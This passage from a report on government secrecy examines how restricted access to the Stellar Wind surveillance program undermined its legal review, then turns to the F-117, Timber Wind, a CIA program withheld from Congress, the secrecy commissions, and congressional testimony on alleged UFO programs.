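| Justice Department outside the FBI | Attorney General John Ashcroft and John Yoo in October 2001; James Baker on January 11, 2002 | Nobody else until Yoo left in May 2003; the first lawyers responsible for terrorism prosecutions in mid-2004 |
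| Surveillance court | The presiding judge, on January 31, 2002 | The next presiding judge in May 2002; the other judges in January 2006 |
| Congress | The four leaders of the intelligence committees, on October 25, 2001 | Eight leaders attended an emergency meeting on March 10, 2004 |

Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff, David Ayres, access to the program, but neither received it. Gonzales remembered Ashcroft complaining that this was "inconvenient" but never had the impression that it harmed the department's legal advice.

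The NSA's inspector general waited ten months for access to the program. The agency's general counsel at the time said the President wouldn't allow it sooner, while Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate before the program had settled down. The inspector general's office then did ten reviews and three investigations. It found errors, such as numbers that the NSA was still monitoring after it should have stopped, but no intentional misuse. These findings are decent evidence that NSA staff tried to follow the President's orders, but not that the orders were lawful, which was a question for the Justice Department.

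The NSA's lawyers also had to take that question largely on trust. They checked proposed targets against the President's order and told Hayden they thought the program was lawful. Yet the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General records that in 2003 the NSA could not get access to the Justice Department's legal opinions. It is hard to see a security reason for withholding them, because these lawyers already knew about the program. They probably understood the surveillance better than Yoo did, so they were the people most likely to notice if his opinions described it incorrectly.

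### One lawyer's opinions

Yoo was a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the President and the Attorney General on difficult legal questions. Other lawyers normally review the office's opinions rigorously, and its head is supposed to know about all of them. Jay Bybee, who ran the office from November 2001 to March 2003, never gained access to Stellar Wind. He learned from news reports that Yoo had been writing opinions on it.

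How Yoo got the job is still unclear. Bybee had put him in charge of national security because he had more experience of it than the other deputies. Bybee thought Yoo's White House connections and scholarship on presidential power in wartime made him "the White House's guy". Levin recalled telling Ashcroft that it wasn't fair for him to be the only Justice Department official who knew about the program, and said Ashcroft then got permission for one adviser. Gonzales said the President decided to admit Yoo, but he didn't know how Yoo became the department's main contact on the program.

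Ashcroft certified the first order "as to form and legality" on the day he learned of the program. According to Levin, who wasn't in the room, Ashcroft said the order was "pushed in front of" him. Yoo had already written two memos about hypothetical surveillance programs, but he didn't finish an opinion on the actual program until November 2, four weeks after it began. He noted in the opinion that it hadn't gone through the usual review, because the subject was so sensitive and time was short.

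Yoo conceded that the President's order was "in tension with FISA", but he argued that FISA was only a safe harbor, meaning that surveillance under a court order was certainly legal but the President could also act without one. To restrict the President's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security, Yoo wrote, Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it hadn't. He also thought the searches were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, since courts had allowed warrantless searches at borders and sobriety checkpoints, and the government had a stronger interest in protecting the country than in catching drunk drivers.

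Later lawyers found three serious problems with this:

1. Yoo didn't mention FISA's 15-day exception after a declaration of war. If Congress allowed warrantless surveillance for 15 days in wartime, it had presumably thought about wartime and meant the law to apply after that.
2. He left out *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a President's power is at its weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.
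3. He described some of the surveillance inaccurately, so his opinions didn't cover what the NSA was actually doing.

The first two problems are partly matters of legal judgment, and a lawyer with Yoo's view of the presidency could have discussed both and reached the same conclusion. The third doesn't depend on one's view of presidential power, because an opinion that misdescribes a program can't show that the program is legal.

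### New lawyers read the opinions

Yoo left the department in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another department lawyer, to replace him as Ashcroft's adviser on the program. Philbin soon noticed the missing wartime exception. In August he told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems but that its conclusions were probably right, and he began writing a new opinion.

Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel on October 6. Philbin pressed for him to be given access to the program, and Addington replied that Philbin would have to justify the request before it went to the President. Goldsmith got access on November 17 and agreed that the opinions were flawed.

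The two men developed a different argument. FISA allowed surveillance that another statute authorized, and they reasoned that the September 2001 resolution on military force was such a statute, since armies have long intercepted enemy communications. This argument could support listening to al-Qaeda's calls, but they doubted that it covered some of the other collection. It also seems odd that a resolution that didn't mention surveillance would allow years of it without a court order, when FISA allowed only 15 days after a formal declaration of war. Still, they at least tried to fit the program within the laws Congress had passed.

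Goldsmith and Philbin advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the surveillance while they worked, and he did so in December 2003 and January 2004. In December they told Gonzales and Addington that the program might not be able to continue in its current form. The White House officials said they would "pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. But according to Goldsmith's notes, they bristled when he asked them to admit James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, to the program. They agreed in late January.

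In their declassified summary, the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) date Comey's briefing to March 12, 2004. That date must be wrong, because Comey had already discussed the program with Mueller on March 1 and with Ashcroft on March 4, and by March 12 the worst of the dispute was over. Comey accepted Goldsmith's criticisms and was particularly troubled that the government was ignoring an act of Congress without fully informing Congress.

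### March 2004

The President's order was due to expire on March 11. Comey and Ashcroft had lunch on March 4 and agreed that the program had legal problems. A few hours later Ashcroft went to the hospital with severe pancreatitis. The next day Goldsmith wrote a memo concluding that Comey could act as Attorney General. The memo listed Gonzales as receiving a copy.

Gonzales then asked Goldsmith for a letter stating that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey reread the opinions to see whether they could provide the letter, and concluded that Yoo had not accurately described some of the collection. On March 6 they told the White House that that part of the collection had to stop. Gonzales and Addington disagreed the next day, and on March 9 Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension, which Goldsmith refused to recommend.

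Cheney attended two meetings on March 9. At the first, without the Justice Department's lawyers, he suggested that the President might have to renew the program without the department's approval. Mueller answered that he "could have a problem with that". At the second, according to Comey, Cheney warned him that refusing would put thousands of lives at risk, but Comey still refused.

On the afternoon of March 10, Cheney and other officials briefed eight congressional leaders at the White House without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the leaders' consensus was that the program should continue. Three of the Democrats present, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, later denied there had been a consensus. The Justice Department's inspector general didn't try to interview the leaders because what they had said was outside the scope of the review. The inquiry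 therefore left the disagreement unresolved.

Bush then sent Gonzales and White House chief of staff Andrew Card to see Ashcroft in intensive care. Ashcroft's wife had tried to keep even phone calls from him. Ayres warned Comey, who hurried to the hospital and asked Mueller to come as a witness. Goldsmith and Philbin came too, and the lawyers told Ashcroft not to sign anything.

Gonzales and Card arrived at 7:35 p.m. with the renewal in an envelope. Comey testified that Ashcroft explained his legal objections "in very strong terms", then said he wasn't the Attorney General at the moment and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes. Mueller arrived moments later and wrote that Ashcroft was "feeble, barely articulate, clearly stressed". Card later told Mueller that he and Gonzales hadn't known Comey was acting as Attorney General. That is hard to reconcile with Goldsmith's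 memo, unless Gonzales never read his copy.

Bush renewed the program the next morning. Gonzales certified the order in place of the Attorney General, and its text now stated that the President's powers as commander in chief overrode FISA and that the Attorney General had approved the same activities before. Ashcroft later objected to the statement about his approval. He wrote that he had been certifying the orders under a false impression and realized this only after Philbin and Goldsmith explained what the NSA was doing.

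Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. Mueller wrote his by hand at about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, saying that he would have to withdraw the FBI from the program and would resign if the President ordered it to continue without further legal advice. Comey believed that Ashcroft and several other senior officials might also leave.

Later that morning Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone. Comey came away thinking that the President's staff hadn't fully told Bush about the department's objections, though they had known about them for weeks. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey to fix the legal problems, and nobody resigned. Comey let the FBI keep cooperating in the meantime, because Goldsmith advised that the President's legal decision bound the whole executive branch.

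On March 16 Comey advised the White House in writing to stop the unsupported activities immediately. Gonzales replied that the President had already settled the legal question. The next day Bush decided to end or modify the activities that the lawyers couldn't defend. He signed the changes on March 19 and April 2. Goldsmith and Philbin finished a 108-page opinion on the rest of the program on May 6.

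The released documents still do not show exactly what the lawyers wanted to stop. According to the inspectors general, the hospital dispute was about activities other than the interception of calls and emails to or from suspected al-Qaeda members, so it probably concerned the bulk collection of records. Email records seem most likely, because the administration took that part of the program to the surveillance court first, and the court approved it on July 14, 2004.

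### The surveillance court and the prosecutors

The secrecy also caused trouble for officials who dealt with the program's results without knowing their source. James Baker ran the Justice Department office that applied to the surveillance court for FISA orders. He learned of Stellar Wind only because he noticed "strange, unattributed language" in an application. He realized his office would be using information from a program the court didn't know about.

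On January 17, 2002, Ashcroft signed a memo ordering Baker to keep filing applications without telling the court. Baker had agreed to this as a temporary measure and drafted the memo himself. But when another such application arrived, he asked the department's ethics advisers, who told him he owed the judges special candor because no one argues the other side before that court. Baker refused to sign, so Levin signed instead and took the application to a judge's home, where he mentioned only a "special classified program". The judge approved it without asking questions. When Levin told Addington that he agreed with Baker about informing the court, Addington said Baker should be fired for insubordination.

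The White House soon agreed to tell the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth. At the White House, his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, read a letter from Yoo about the program's legality, but she couldn't keep a copy or take notes. She repeatedly asked the administration to tell the other judges about the program, without success.

Baker and the two judges devised a procedure so that Stellar Wind could not affect the court's orders unnoticed. His staff sent the NSA every passage in a terrorism application that came from NSA intelligence, along with every phone number and email address the application targeted. The NSA answered "yes" or "no" to show whether each was connected to Stellar Wind. Lamberth wanted Baker to tell him about the connected passages, while Kollar-Kotelly had them removed and at first handled all the affected cases herself.

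Baker's staff did this work without knowing why. He told one senior colleague, Peggy Skelly-Nolen, that he had to tell her something he couldn't tell her. Some lawyers were so uncomfortable that she gave their cases to others. Only Attorney General Ashcroft and his deputy, Thompson, could approve applications. An aide advised Thompson not to sign the affected ones because Thompson didn't know about the program, so Ashcroft had to sign them all. When Ashcroft was abroad, he sometimes got only the signature page by fax, with a note that the application was proper from Baker or from Skelly-Nolen, who didn't have access to Stellar Wind either.

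The Justice Department's inspector general called these problems foreseeable and avoidable, and concluded that the delay in telling the court had endangered the department's relationship with it. But the inspectors found no case in which the procedure had stopped the government from getting an order it needed. The main harms were probably lost time, overworked officials and a court where, for years, only one judge knew about the program.

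Restricting access to the program may have caused a more serious problem in criminal trials. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* and the rules of criminal procedure, prosecutors must give defendants certain evidence, including evidence that helps the defense. The department knew by 2002 that Stellar Wind might have collected such evidence. In 2003 it assigned the disclosure question to Yoo, who had no responsibility for terrorism prosecutions. No lawyer with that responsibility gained access to the program until mid-2004. In 2009 the inspector general recommended that the department consider re-examining past cases for evidence it should have disclosed. The public documents don't show whether any defendant was harmed.

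### Was the program useful?

Hayden believed that Stellar Wind would almost certainly have led the government to two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier. Other senior officials valued it as an early warning system. They also valued its coverage of calls between terrorists abroad and people in the United States, because they thought intercepting those calls under FISA took too long.

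The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Stellar Wind had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The FBI examined a sample of the leads it had received from the program from October 2001 to December 2005, and found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution, which meant helping to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant about terrorism. A second study, of leads from August 2004 onward, found no significant contributions. FBI leaders still judged the program "of value".

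As Mueller argued to the investigators, a low success rate doesn't prove that the program was worthless, because one good lead could save many lives. But every lead took agents' time, and often meant that the FBI searched databases for information about someone with no link to terrorism.

Secrecy made the leads less useful. One counterterrorism agent in the FBI's Chicago office thought they were "stupid" because they came without context or clear instructions. In September 2002 he moved to headquarters, took over the unit that handled them and learned their source. He found that analysts were mostly retyping the NSA's reports and sending them to field offices. He called the bureau's effort "half-baked" and sent an agent to the NSA to explain what investigators needed.

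The CIA had a similar problem. At first, its people on the access list included a disproportionate number of senior managers and too few of the analysts who could have used the information. The analysts who did have access got no training beyond their first briefing. Secrecy also made the program hard to evaluate, since the NSA often disguised the source of its reports. CIA analysts could have relied on Stellar Wind without knowing it, so the inspectors may have somewhat underestimated its value.

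### The case for so much secrecy

Officials in October 2001 had good reason to fear another attack, and al-Qaeda could have learned from a leak which calls to avoid. The administration also told some people outside the White House about the program. The Attorney General certified it, the court's presiding judge knew about it from January 2002, and Hayden and his successor gave 49 briefings to legislators and their staff, 17 of them before the press exposed the program. Hayden said that nobody at these briefings suggested stopping it. Lamberth said after his briefing that the legal question depended on whether the government could get five votes on the Supreme Court, but that he was "comfortable with it."

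Supporters can also argue, with some merit, that FISA was too slow for this work. When the surveillance court took over in January 2007, one judge approved a broad order for intercepting the communications of foreign targets. That spring another judge rejected the legal theory behind it, and the number of foreign targets fell sharply because the ordinary process was so laborious. Congress then changed the law.

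But Congress might have changed the law in 2001 as well. In the days after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would have let the President conduct this kind of surveillance without a court order. The NSA's general counsel wrote to Gonzales about the proposal on September 20. The inspectors found no reply and couldn't learn why nobody pursued the idea.

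The other safeguards were also weaker than they sound. Ashcroft signed on the advice of one lawyer, who had misdescribed the program, and Lamberth wasn't asked to approve it. The White House decided which legislators heard about the program, although agencies already had a general legal duty to keep the intelligence committees informed. The more specific law on programs the President directs came only in 2022. The legislators' silence is some evidence that they accepted the surveillance they heard about, but few could have tested the legal argument without help from lawyers.

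The argument about leaks explains why the access list was short better than it explains who was left off. Hayden briefed 80 to 90 people at the start. Adding Bybee, Thompson and two or three experienced reviewers would have increased the risk only slightly, and they could have checked the opinion everyone else was relying on.

The Justice Department's inspector general reached much the same judgment. The office found it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the department had relied on one lawyer, and concluded that the lack of review had contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed. It said the White House's strict control of access had undermined the department's ability to do its job. It also said Ashcroft had been responsible for recognizing that he needed more lawyers, though it couldn't determine how hard he had tried to get them.

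The timing supports this conclusion, because Philbin had joined the same office as Yoo in 2001, under the same administration, and he found a major omission within about three months of Yoo's departure. He might have been more lenient amid the fear just after the attacks, and a second lawyer in October 2001 might have agreed with Yoo about presidential power. But a reviewer who compared the opinion with what the NSA was doing would have had a good chance of finding the factual mistakes, much as an AI safety reviewer with access to a secret model could check claims about it.

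More review would probably not have ended Stellar Wind. Goldsmith's opinion defended most of it, and all three kinds of collection later continued in some form under the surveillance court. But the reviewers did make the President stop or change the parts that the Justice Department couldn't justify.

### What the inquiry could establish

Congress ordered the review in a law that Bush signed on July 10, 2008. The law required the inspectors general of the participating agencies to examine all the facts needed to describe the program, including who had access to the legal reviews. Together, they could see much more of the program than any one agency could. The Justice Department's inspector general could study Yoo's opinions, the NSA's could examine the collection itself, and the CIA's could ask whether the results had helped.

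The five offices read thousands of documents and conducted about 200 interviews, of which the Justice Department's inspector general did about 80. Their account of March 2004 is especially reliable because it draws on records made at the time as well as on what rivals remembered five years later. Mueller and Goldsmith had taken notes, and Ashcroft's guards had recorded when people came and went.

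An order from Congress mattered because the president could also keep investigators off the access list. In 2006 Gonzales, by then Attorney General, asked Bush to give the department's ethics office access to the program so it could investigate the lawyers' conduct. Bush at first refused, and the office didn't get access until 2007. It still hadn't finished its investigation when the joint report came out.

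Despite Congress's order, Addington, Ashcroft, Card, Yoo and former CIA director George Tenet declined to be interviewed or didn't respond. The inspectors general also list former Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz in their classified summary. Without these people's testimony, the inspectors general couldn't establish why the White House chose Yoo or what it discussed with him. They could show that the access rules had prevented proper legal review, but not whether anyone had designed the rules to do so.

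The inspectors delivered their report on July 10, 2009, exactly a year after the law passed. This was almost eight years after Bush's first order and more than three years after *The New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005. The detailed volumes did not become public until 2015. If prosecutors in 2003 had unknowingly withheld Stellar Wind evidence that could have helped a defendant, that person would have waited six years for the inspector general even to recommend reviewing old cases.

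## Other declassified programs and official reviews of the system

The A-12 and Stellar Wind went wrong, but the Pentagon hid the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, for about ten years and got an aircraft that worked. Other declassified programs went less well, and since the early 1990s two commissions and several Pentagon officials have tried to judge the system as a whole.

### The F-117

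The Air Force decided to develop a full-size stealth fighter in December 1978, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet*. The aircraft, the F-117, first flew in June 1981, but the Pentagon didn't admit it existed until November 1988. The public, including the families of the unit's pilots and mechanics, first saw it up close in April 1990, when two pilots flew their F-117s to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

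Lockheed took 31 months from the go-ahead to fly the first F-117 and 60 months to give the Air Force a usable force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*. The aircraft was in service for about five years before the Pentagon acknowledged it. Lockheed built 59 at a "flyaway" cost of $42.6 million each, excluding development. The whole program cost $6.265 billion, including $2 billion for development, according to All-Aero's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk* (2025). That works out at about $106 million per aircraft. The total is only a rough guide because it comes from an aviation reference site, not an audit, though the site's flyaway cost matches the magazine's. The Navy spent almost $2.7 billion on the A-12 and got no aircraft.

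Secrecy kept pilots from flying the F-117 in daylight, so their unit used 20 older A-7 attack aircraft to keep up their skills.

It is hard to say exactly who in Congress knew about the stealth work. In August 1980 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown said that the Pentagon had briefed "relatively few people" in either branch during its first three years. That number had since grown, partly because Congress was debating a new bomber, according to his statement in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown’s “Invisible” Aircraft*. On August 20 a Pentagon official briefed the House Armed Services Committee on stealth technology and warned its members that absolute secrecy was essential, according to the committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981). Two days later Brown publicly confirmed that the technology existed, because the press had already reported it.

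Brown's statement and the committee's account are about stealth in general, so a legislator could have heard the briefing without learning that Lockheed was building a fighter. The committees' leaders presumably knew, because someone in Congress had to approve the money. From 1980 on, the Pentagon was hiding this particular aircraft rather than stealth itself, including what it looked like, how many there were and where they flew.

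Congress pushed for more openness about the stealth programs it could discuss. In the 1987 law that required reports on SAPs, it also declared that releasing unclassified data on three of them would do no harm, according to the Congressional Research Service. These were the B-2 bomber, a cruise missile and the aircraft that became the A-12. The F-117 wasn't among them, presumably because the Pentagon didn't acknowledge it until 11 months later.

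Air Force officers later cited the F-117 as a model program. Its success shows that a SAP can deliver a difficult aircraft quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that secrecy was the reason. Lockheed built prototypes first, called Have Blue, and used existing avionics in the fighter wherever it could. Both choices would have helped an unclassified program too, and the A-12 program failed even though it was also secret.

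The Pentagon also had some control over how the public first judged the F-117. During the invasion of Panama in December 1989, two F-117s bombed a field near a barracks, and officials quickly leaked that the mission had succeeded. Time's *Bombing Run on Congress* called this a public relations campaign aimed at the legislators who funded the aircraft. That is the magazine's interpretation of the Pentagon's motives, but it is hard to see a military need for stealth, since Panama had no effective radar.

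### Timber Wind

Timber Wind was a plan for a rocket engine powered by a nuclear reactor. A nuclear rocket gets more push from each pound of propellant than a chemical one, and the Pentagon's missile defense office hoped to use the engine in an interceptor. The office ran it as an unacknowledged SAP until somebody leaked its existence in 1991.

Steven Aftergood was studying reactor safety at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, when he began reading documents about the program and interviewing officials. FCW's *A career as a secrecy watchdog* (2006) reports that he became convinced the military was hiding it mostly to avoid public controversy. His suspicion is plausible, because many people would have objected to launching reactors on rockets.

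FAS complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose auditors reported in December 1992. According to FAS, they confirmed that the missile defense office had been wrong to make Timber Wind an unacknowledged SAP. FCW says the excessive secrecy had limited debate about missile defense technology. Both accounts lean toward Aftergood's side, and a finding that officials used the wrong label doesn't prove that they did so to avoid debate. Still, the audit is a rare public example of someone outside a program testing the case for special access and rejecting it, although the earlier leak had left little of the program secret.

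The access list for Timber Wind named several hundred people, according to Aftergood's *Nozette and Nuclear Rocketry* (2009). But it didn't include the top staff of the House Armed Services Committee, and the Pentagon gave Congress only partial briefings, as FAS's *Nuclear Rocket Redux* reported at the time. The list did include Stewart Nozette, a scientist whom the FBI arrested in 2009 for allegedly selling secrets to an agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer. There is no sign that he leaked anything about Timber Wind, and Aftergood recalls that he always refused to discuss it.

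Aftergood writes that officials canceled Timber Wind shortly after it became public, but work on the engine continued. The missile defense office had spent $131 million on it, and the Air Force then asked for about $38.9 million for fiscal year 1993 and planned to spend as much each year through 1996, according to GAO. Most of the later work was done openly, so other agencies could compare the engine with alternatives. NASA thought engines based on an older nuclear design might be ready sooner. The Air Force ended the open program in January 1994.

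There may have been a secret successor as well. FAS's *POW/MIA Secrecy* reported in 1993 that the Air Force had set up an unacknowledged SAP called Lofty Thunder to continue the research. The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny this. FAS took that as confirmation, but an official could give the same answer about a program that didn't exist. FAS said it had found traces of Lofty Thunder, but it didn't know the program's budget or purpose.

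Complaints about special access don't always succeed. In 1999 someone complained to a Pentagon hotline about the use of SAP procedures in two Air Force reconnaissance programs, Big Safari and Senior Year. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Allegations Relating to the Security Controls on Two Air Force Programs* (1999) contained no findings or recommendations. That audit is little known, whereas Timber Wind led FAS to start a permanent project on government secrecy.

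### A CIA program that Congress heard about late

In June 2009, four months after becoming CIA director, Leon Panetta learned of a counterterrorism program the agency had begun after the September 11 attacks. Nobody had told the congressional intelligence committees about it. Panetta ended the program and briefed both committees the next day. Press reports described it as a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and said it had never carried out a mission.

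*The New York Times* reported that Panetta had told the committees that Vice President Cheney ordered the CIA not to inform them of the program. Former officials responded that the program had never developed far enough to need a briefing. That defense has some force, because an intelligence agency considers many ideas and can't brief Congress on all of them. But the law requires agencies to report significant anticipated activities as well as current ones, and a plan to kill people abroad that lasted in some form for nearly eight years seems significant enough to report.

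The committees learned of the program because a new director, serving a new President, found it and chose to tell them. A director who had helped plan it would have had less reason to do so.

| Program | Reason for secrecy | Who was excluded | How it came out | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | To stop adversaries learning how to counter it | The public; an unknown share of Congress | The Pentagon announced it in 1988 | 59 aircraft in service |
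| Timber Wind | Officially security; Aftergood suspected fear of controversy | The public; top staff of the House Armed Services Committee | A leak in 1991 | A critical audit; the research moved to other programs |
| CIA counterterrorism program | To protect plans against al-Qaeda leaders | Both intelligence committees | The new CIA director told them in 2009 | The director ended it |

### Congress loses patience

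By 1991 the committees that oversaw SAPs were openly angry about them, as two reports quoted by FAS show. House appropriators wrote that the information on certain programs had been poor the year before and that some of it had since become worse. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the Pentagon delayed its answers, refused staff access, and used "umbrella" programs to hide how many programs there were. It told the Deputy Secretary of Defense to take charge of all SAPs and threatened to stop funding them if the Pentagon didn't restore confidence.

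FAS doubted, with good reason, that the committee meant it. The Senate had just proposed a large funding increase for Timber Wind despite those partial briefings. Unnamed sources told FAS that the increase was "retaliation" for the leak.

Secrecy also let programs avoid outside tests. A 1987 law required the Pentagon to fire on prototypes of new weapons to find their weaknesses. According to FAS, the A-12 was so highly classified that the law didn't cover it, and a National Research Council committee worried that the same would happen with later secret programs.

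The pressure on the Pentagon had some effect. GAO's *Oversight of Special Access Programs Has Increased*, published in the same month as the Timber Wind audit, found that the department was strengthening and centralizing its control of SAPs. FCW credits Aftergood's investigation with prompting more oversight, but GAO had seen the trend as early as 1989 and traced it to pressure from Congress and others, so Aftergood probably helped a change that was already happening. In 1994 the Pentagon created the SAP Oversight Committee, which still reviews the programs.

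### The commissions of 1994 and 1997

Two commissions then examined secrecy across the government. The first, the Joint Security Commission, advised the Secretary of Defense and the head of the CIA, and complained mostly about waste. *Classification Management* (Joint Security Commission, 1994) found that each program manager could set separate security rules. In one case, two military services and the Department of Energy were working on the same technology. One service made it a Top Secret SAP with guards authorized to use deadly force, the other made it a Secret SAP with little more than an access list, and the Department of Energy treated it as ordinary Secret information. The three managers knew about each other but refused to agree on a common standard.

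The commission wrote that making a program unacknowledged "radically increases its cost and severely inhibits oversight". One contractor, for example, had 200 telephones only to hide its links with the government, in addition to 318 secure telephones that other classified contracts required. The government could also pay for the same invention several times.

The commission found that SAPs were also keeping weapons from the people meant to use them. Commanders often didn't hear about a new capability until it was ready, too late to train with it or include it in war plans. Others knew about a capability but were too tightly restricted to do anything with it. During the 1991 Gulf War, one officer regularly flew two captains to American bases in Europe to get intelligence released from its compartments, and they brought back as much paper as they could carry.

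The commission was much less critical of the rules for reporting to Congress. It reviewed them, including those for waived programs, and saw no need for changes, although the Senate committee had threatened to cut off funding only three years earlier. Reporting may have improved since then. The commission was also mainly studying the cost of security, and it worked for the officials who did the reporting.

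The commission did see a need for more independent scrutiny inside the Pentagon, and wanted a security office outside the SAP community with access to every program. Many people believed that officials created SAPs partly to speed up purchasing and limit oversight. The commission also described how some offices got around the rules by giving military plans their own compartments and nondisclosure agreements without calling them SAPs, which would have required high-level approval.

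Congress gave the second commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a broader mandate. In *Rethinking Classification*, the Moynihan Commission (1997) reported that the Pentagon still had no single set of security standards for SAPs, nearly three years after the first commission had asked for one. A security officer from a large contractor brought in a thick pile of forms from different program managers, many of which asked for the same information. Other contractors said that many SAPs seemed to have unlimited budgets for security. Contractors have an interest in simpler rules, but the forms were direct evidence of duplication.

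The Moynihan Commission also heard doubts about the new Oversight Committee. Each year the committee carefully reviewed programs' cost, schedule and performance, but it didn't always consider whether their security measures were worth the cost. Some people thought the members were too senior to know the details. Lower-level officials would have had more time, but they would have needed access to the programs.

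The intelligence agencies had also made progress since 1995, moving an estimated 95 percent of the images from one type of satellite system out of a restricted compartment and down to the Secret level, where many more soldiers could use them. The size of this shift suggests that the agencies had been overprotecting the images, though a change in the threat after the Cold War may partly explain it.

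### The Pentagon criticizes itself

Officials were still making the same complaint thirty years after the Gulf War. At the end of 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed a new classification policy for space programs, replacing one that dated back about 20 years. John Plumb, the assistant secretary for space policy, told reporters that the Pentagon had overused SAPs, which had made it hard to share information with allies and companies, and even between parts of the department, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs*. He said that moving something from a SAP down to Top Secret "brings massive value to the warfighter".

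The new policy sets minimum classifications for various kinds of information, and the military services then review their own programs to see whether each still needs to be a SAP. Plumb said that policy alone was not enough reason to hide something in a SAP and that there had to be "technical aspects to it". If the services needed that reminder, some of them had probably been using special access out of habit.

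Plumb's criticism of his own department is better evidence than the same criticism from a campaigner, because he had access to the programs and some reason to defend them. But he didn't say how many programs had been wrongly restricted, and the policy itself is classified. He also wasn't trying to open the programs to the public, and said that making things unclassified was "not actually a thing I'm all that concerned about". Moving a program down to Top Secret makes it easier for a cleared auditor or lawyer to examine, but that would be a side effect.

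Edwards (2024) reported in *Pentagon Establishes New Special Access Program Policy* that the department's broader SAP directive took effect on September 12, 2024. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a count of the programs it has since closed or moved to ordinary classification, so it is unclear whether either reform has reduced the use of SAPs.

Critics outside the Pentagon thought the number of SAPs was growing. Sokolski (2023), in *Over-classification*, described an "unhindered proliferation" of SAPs and reported that several members of Congress were frustrated by their rising cost. He also wrote that even the professional staff of the committees responsible for SAPs rarely got access, and that those who did had too many programs to oversee properly. His group, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, held workshops with people who knew the system well, but he gives no figures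 for the growth. His description of staff access is also bleaker than the Pentagon's rules suggest. The description and the rules could both be accurate if SAPCO often refuses or delays approval, or if the few staff it admits can't keep up.

### How many programs there are, and how many fail

The best public counts date from the 1990s. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission said only that there were more than a hundred approved Pentagon SAPs. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission put the number at about 150, down from 200 in the late 1980s. Over the same period, the intelligence agencies cut their compartments from about 800 to 300, though some of that reduction may have come from merging compartments instead of ending the secrecy.

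Even the 1997 figure is approximate, because the exact number was classified. It left out SAPs that officials had created but not yet formally approved, as well as the subcompartments that the commission called "SAPs within SAPs". The Pentagon now counts those subcompartments, so outsiders could not tell whether a higher total today reflected growth in the system or only the broader definition.

Total spending is even less clear. The Pentagon doesn't seem to publish a figure for all its SAPs, and the Moynihan Commission noted that one agency may pay for a program that another manages, which makes the total hard even for insiders to add up. The individual program costs that have become public, from $131 million for Timber Wind to $6.265 billion for the F-117, are a poor guide to the average.

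Dividing the known failures by the number of programs does not give a reliable failure rate. The A-12 and Timber Wind were both running around the time when there were 200 SAPs, which would give 1 percent. But 200 counts only the programs that existed at one moment, and more would have existed over time as old ones ended and new ones began. If each lasted eight years (an invented figure), a system of that size would go through 750 programs in 30 years. The number of failures is even less certain, since both of these became public only after a collapse or a leak.

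People would also disagree about what to count. Timber Wind broke secrecy rules, but $131 million is not an outrageous price for research into an engine that might have worked. The F-117 was a fine aircraft, though its success doesn't show whether Congress had enough information to judge it. The CIA program seems to have accomplished nothing, and the main objection was that nobody had told the committees about it.

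The Pentagon might not be able to work out the failure rate either. It lacks historians and records managers with the right access, so its own histories of SAPs are becoming "increasingly spotty", according to Sokolski. GAO's 1989 review of about 30 programs came closest to a fair sample, but it mostly examined how well the Pentagon oversaw them. To measure failure, somebody with access to every program would have to pick closed ones at random, including those that nobody had complained about, and judge them all by the same standard. No such study has been made public.

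## Witness testimony without documents: Congress and the alleged UFO programs

The investigators who examined the A-12 and Stellar Wind could read the programs' files. In July 2023, Congress heard a much bigger allegation, with almost no public documents to support it. In his *Opening Statement* to a House subcommittee, David Grusch (2023) said officials had told him of a secret program that had spent decades recovering crashed craft and trying to copy their technology. He said the government was shielding such work from congressional oversight.

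Officials now call UFOs unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), a name that doesn't imply aliens. The Pentagon set up the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) in July 2022 to investigate them. According to AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), drones, balloons, birds, satellites and sensor faults can all count as UAP if the observer can't identify them at first.

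For oversight, whether Congress could find out that an agency had hidden a special access program matters more than what was in the sky. Legislators would have had the same difficulty checking Grusch's story if he had alleged a secret bomber, though they would have found it easier to believe.

### What Grusch saw and what others told him

Grusch was an intelligence officer for 14 years, in the Air Force and at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. From 2019 to 2021 he served on the UAP Task Force, an earlier Pentagon effort. In 2019 its director asked him to identify every SAP and CAP the task force needed. He testified that his other duties had already given him access to "literally all relevant compartments". People then told him about the crash program, but officials refused him access to it. He reported what he had learned to his superiors and several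 inspectors general, and says he suffered retaliation for it.

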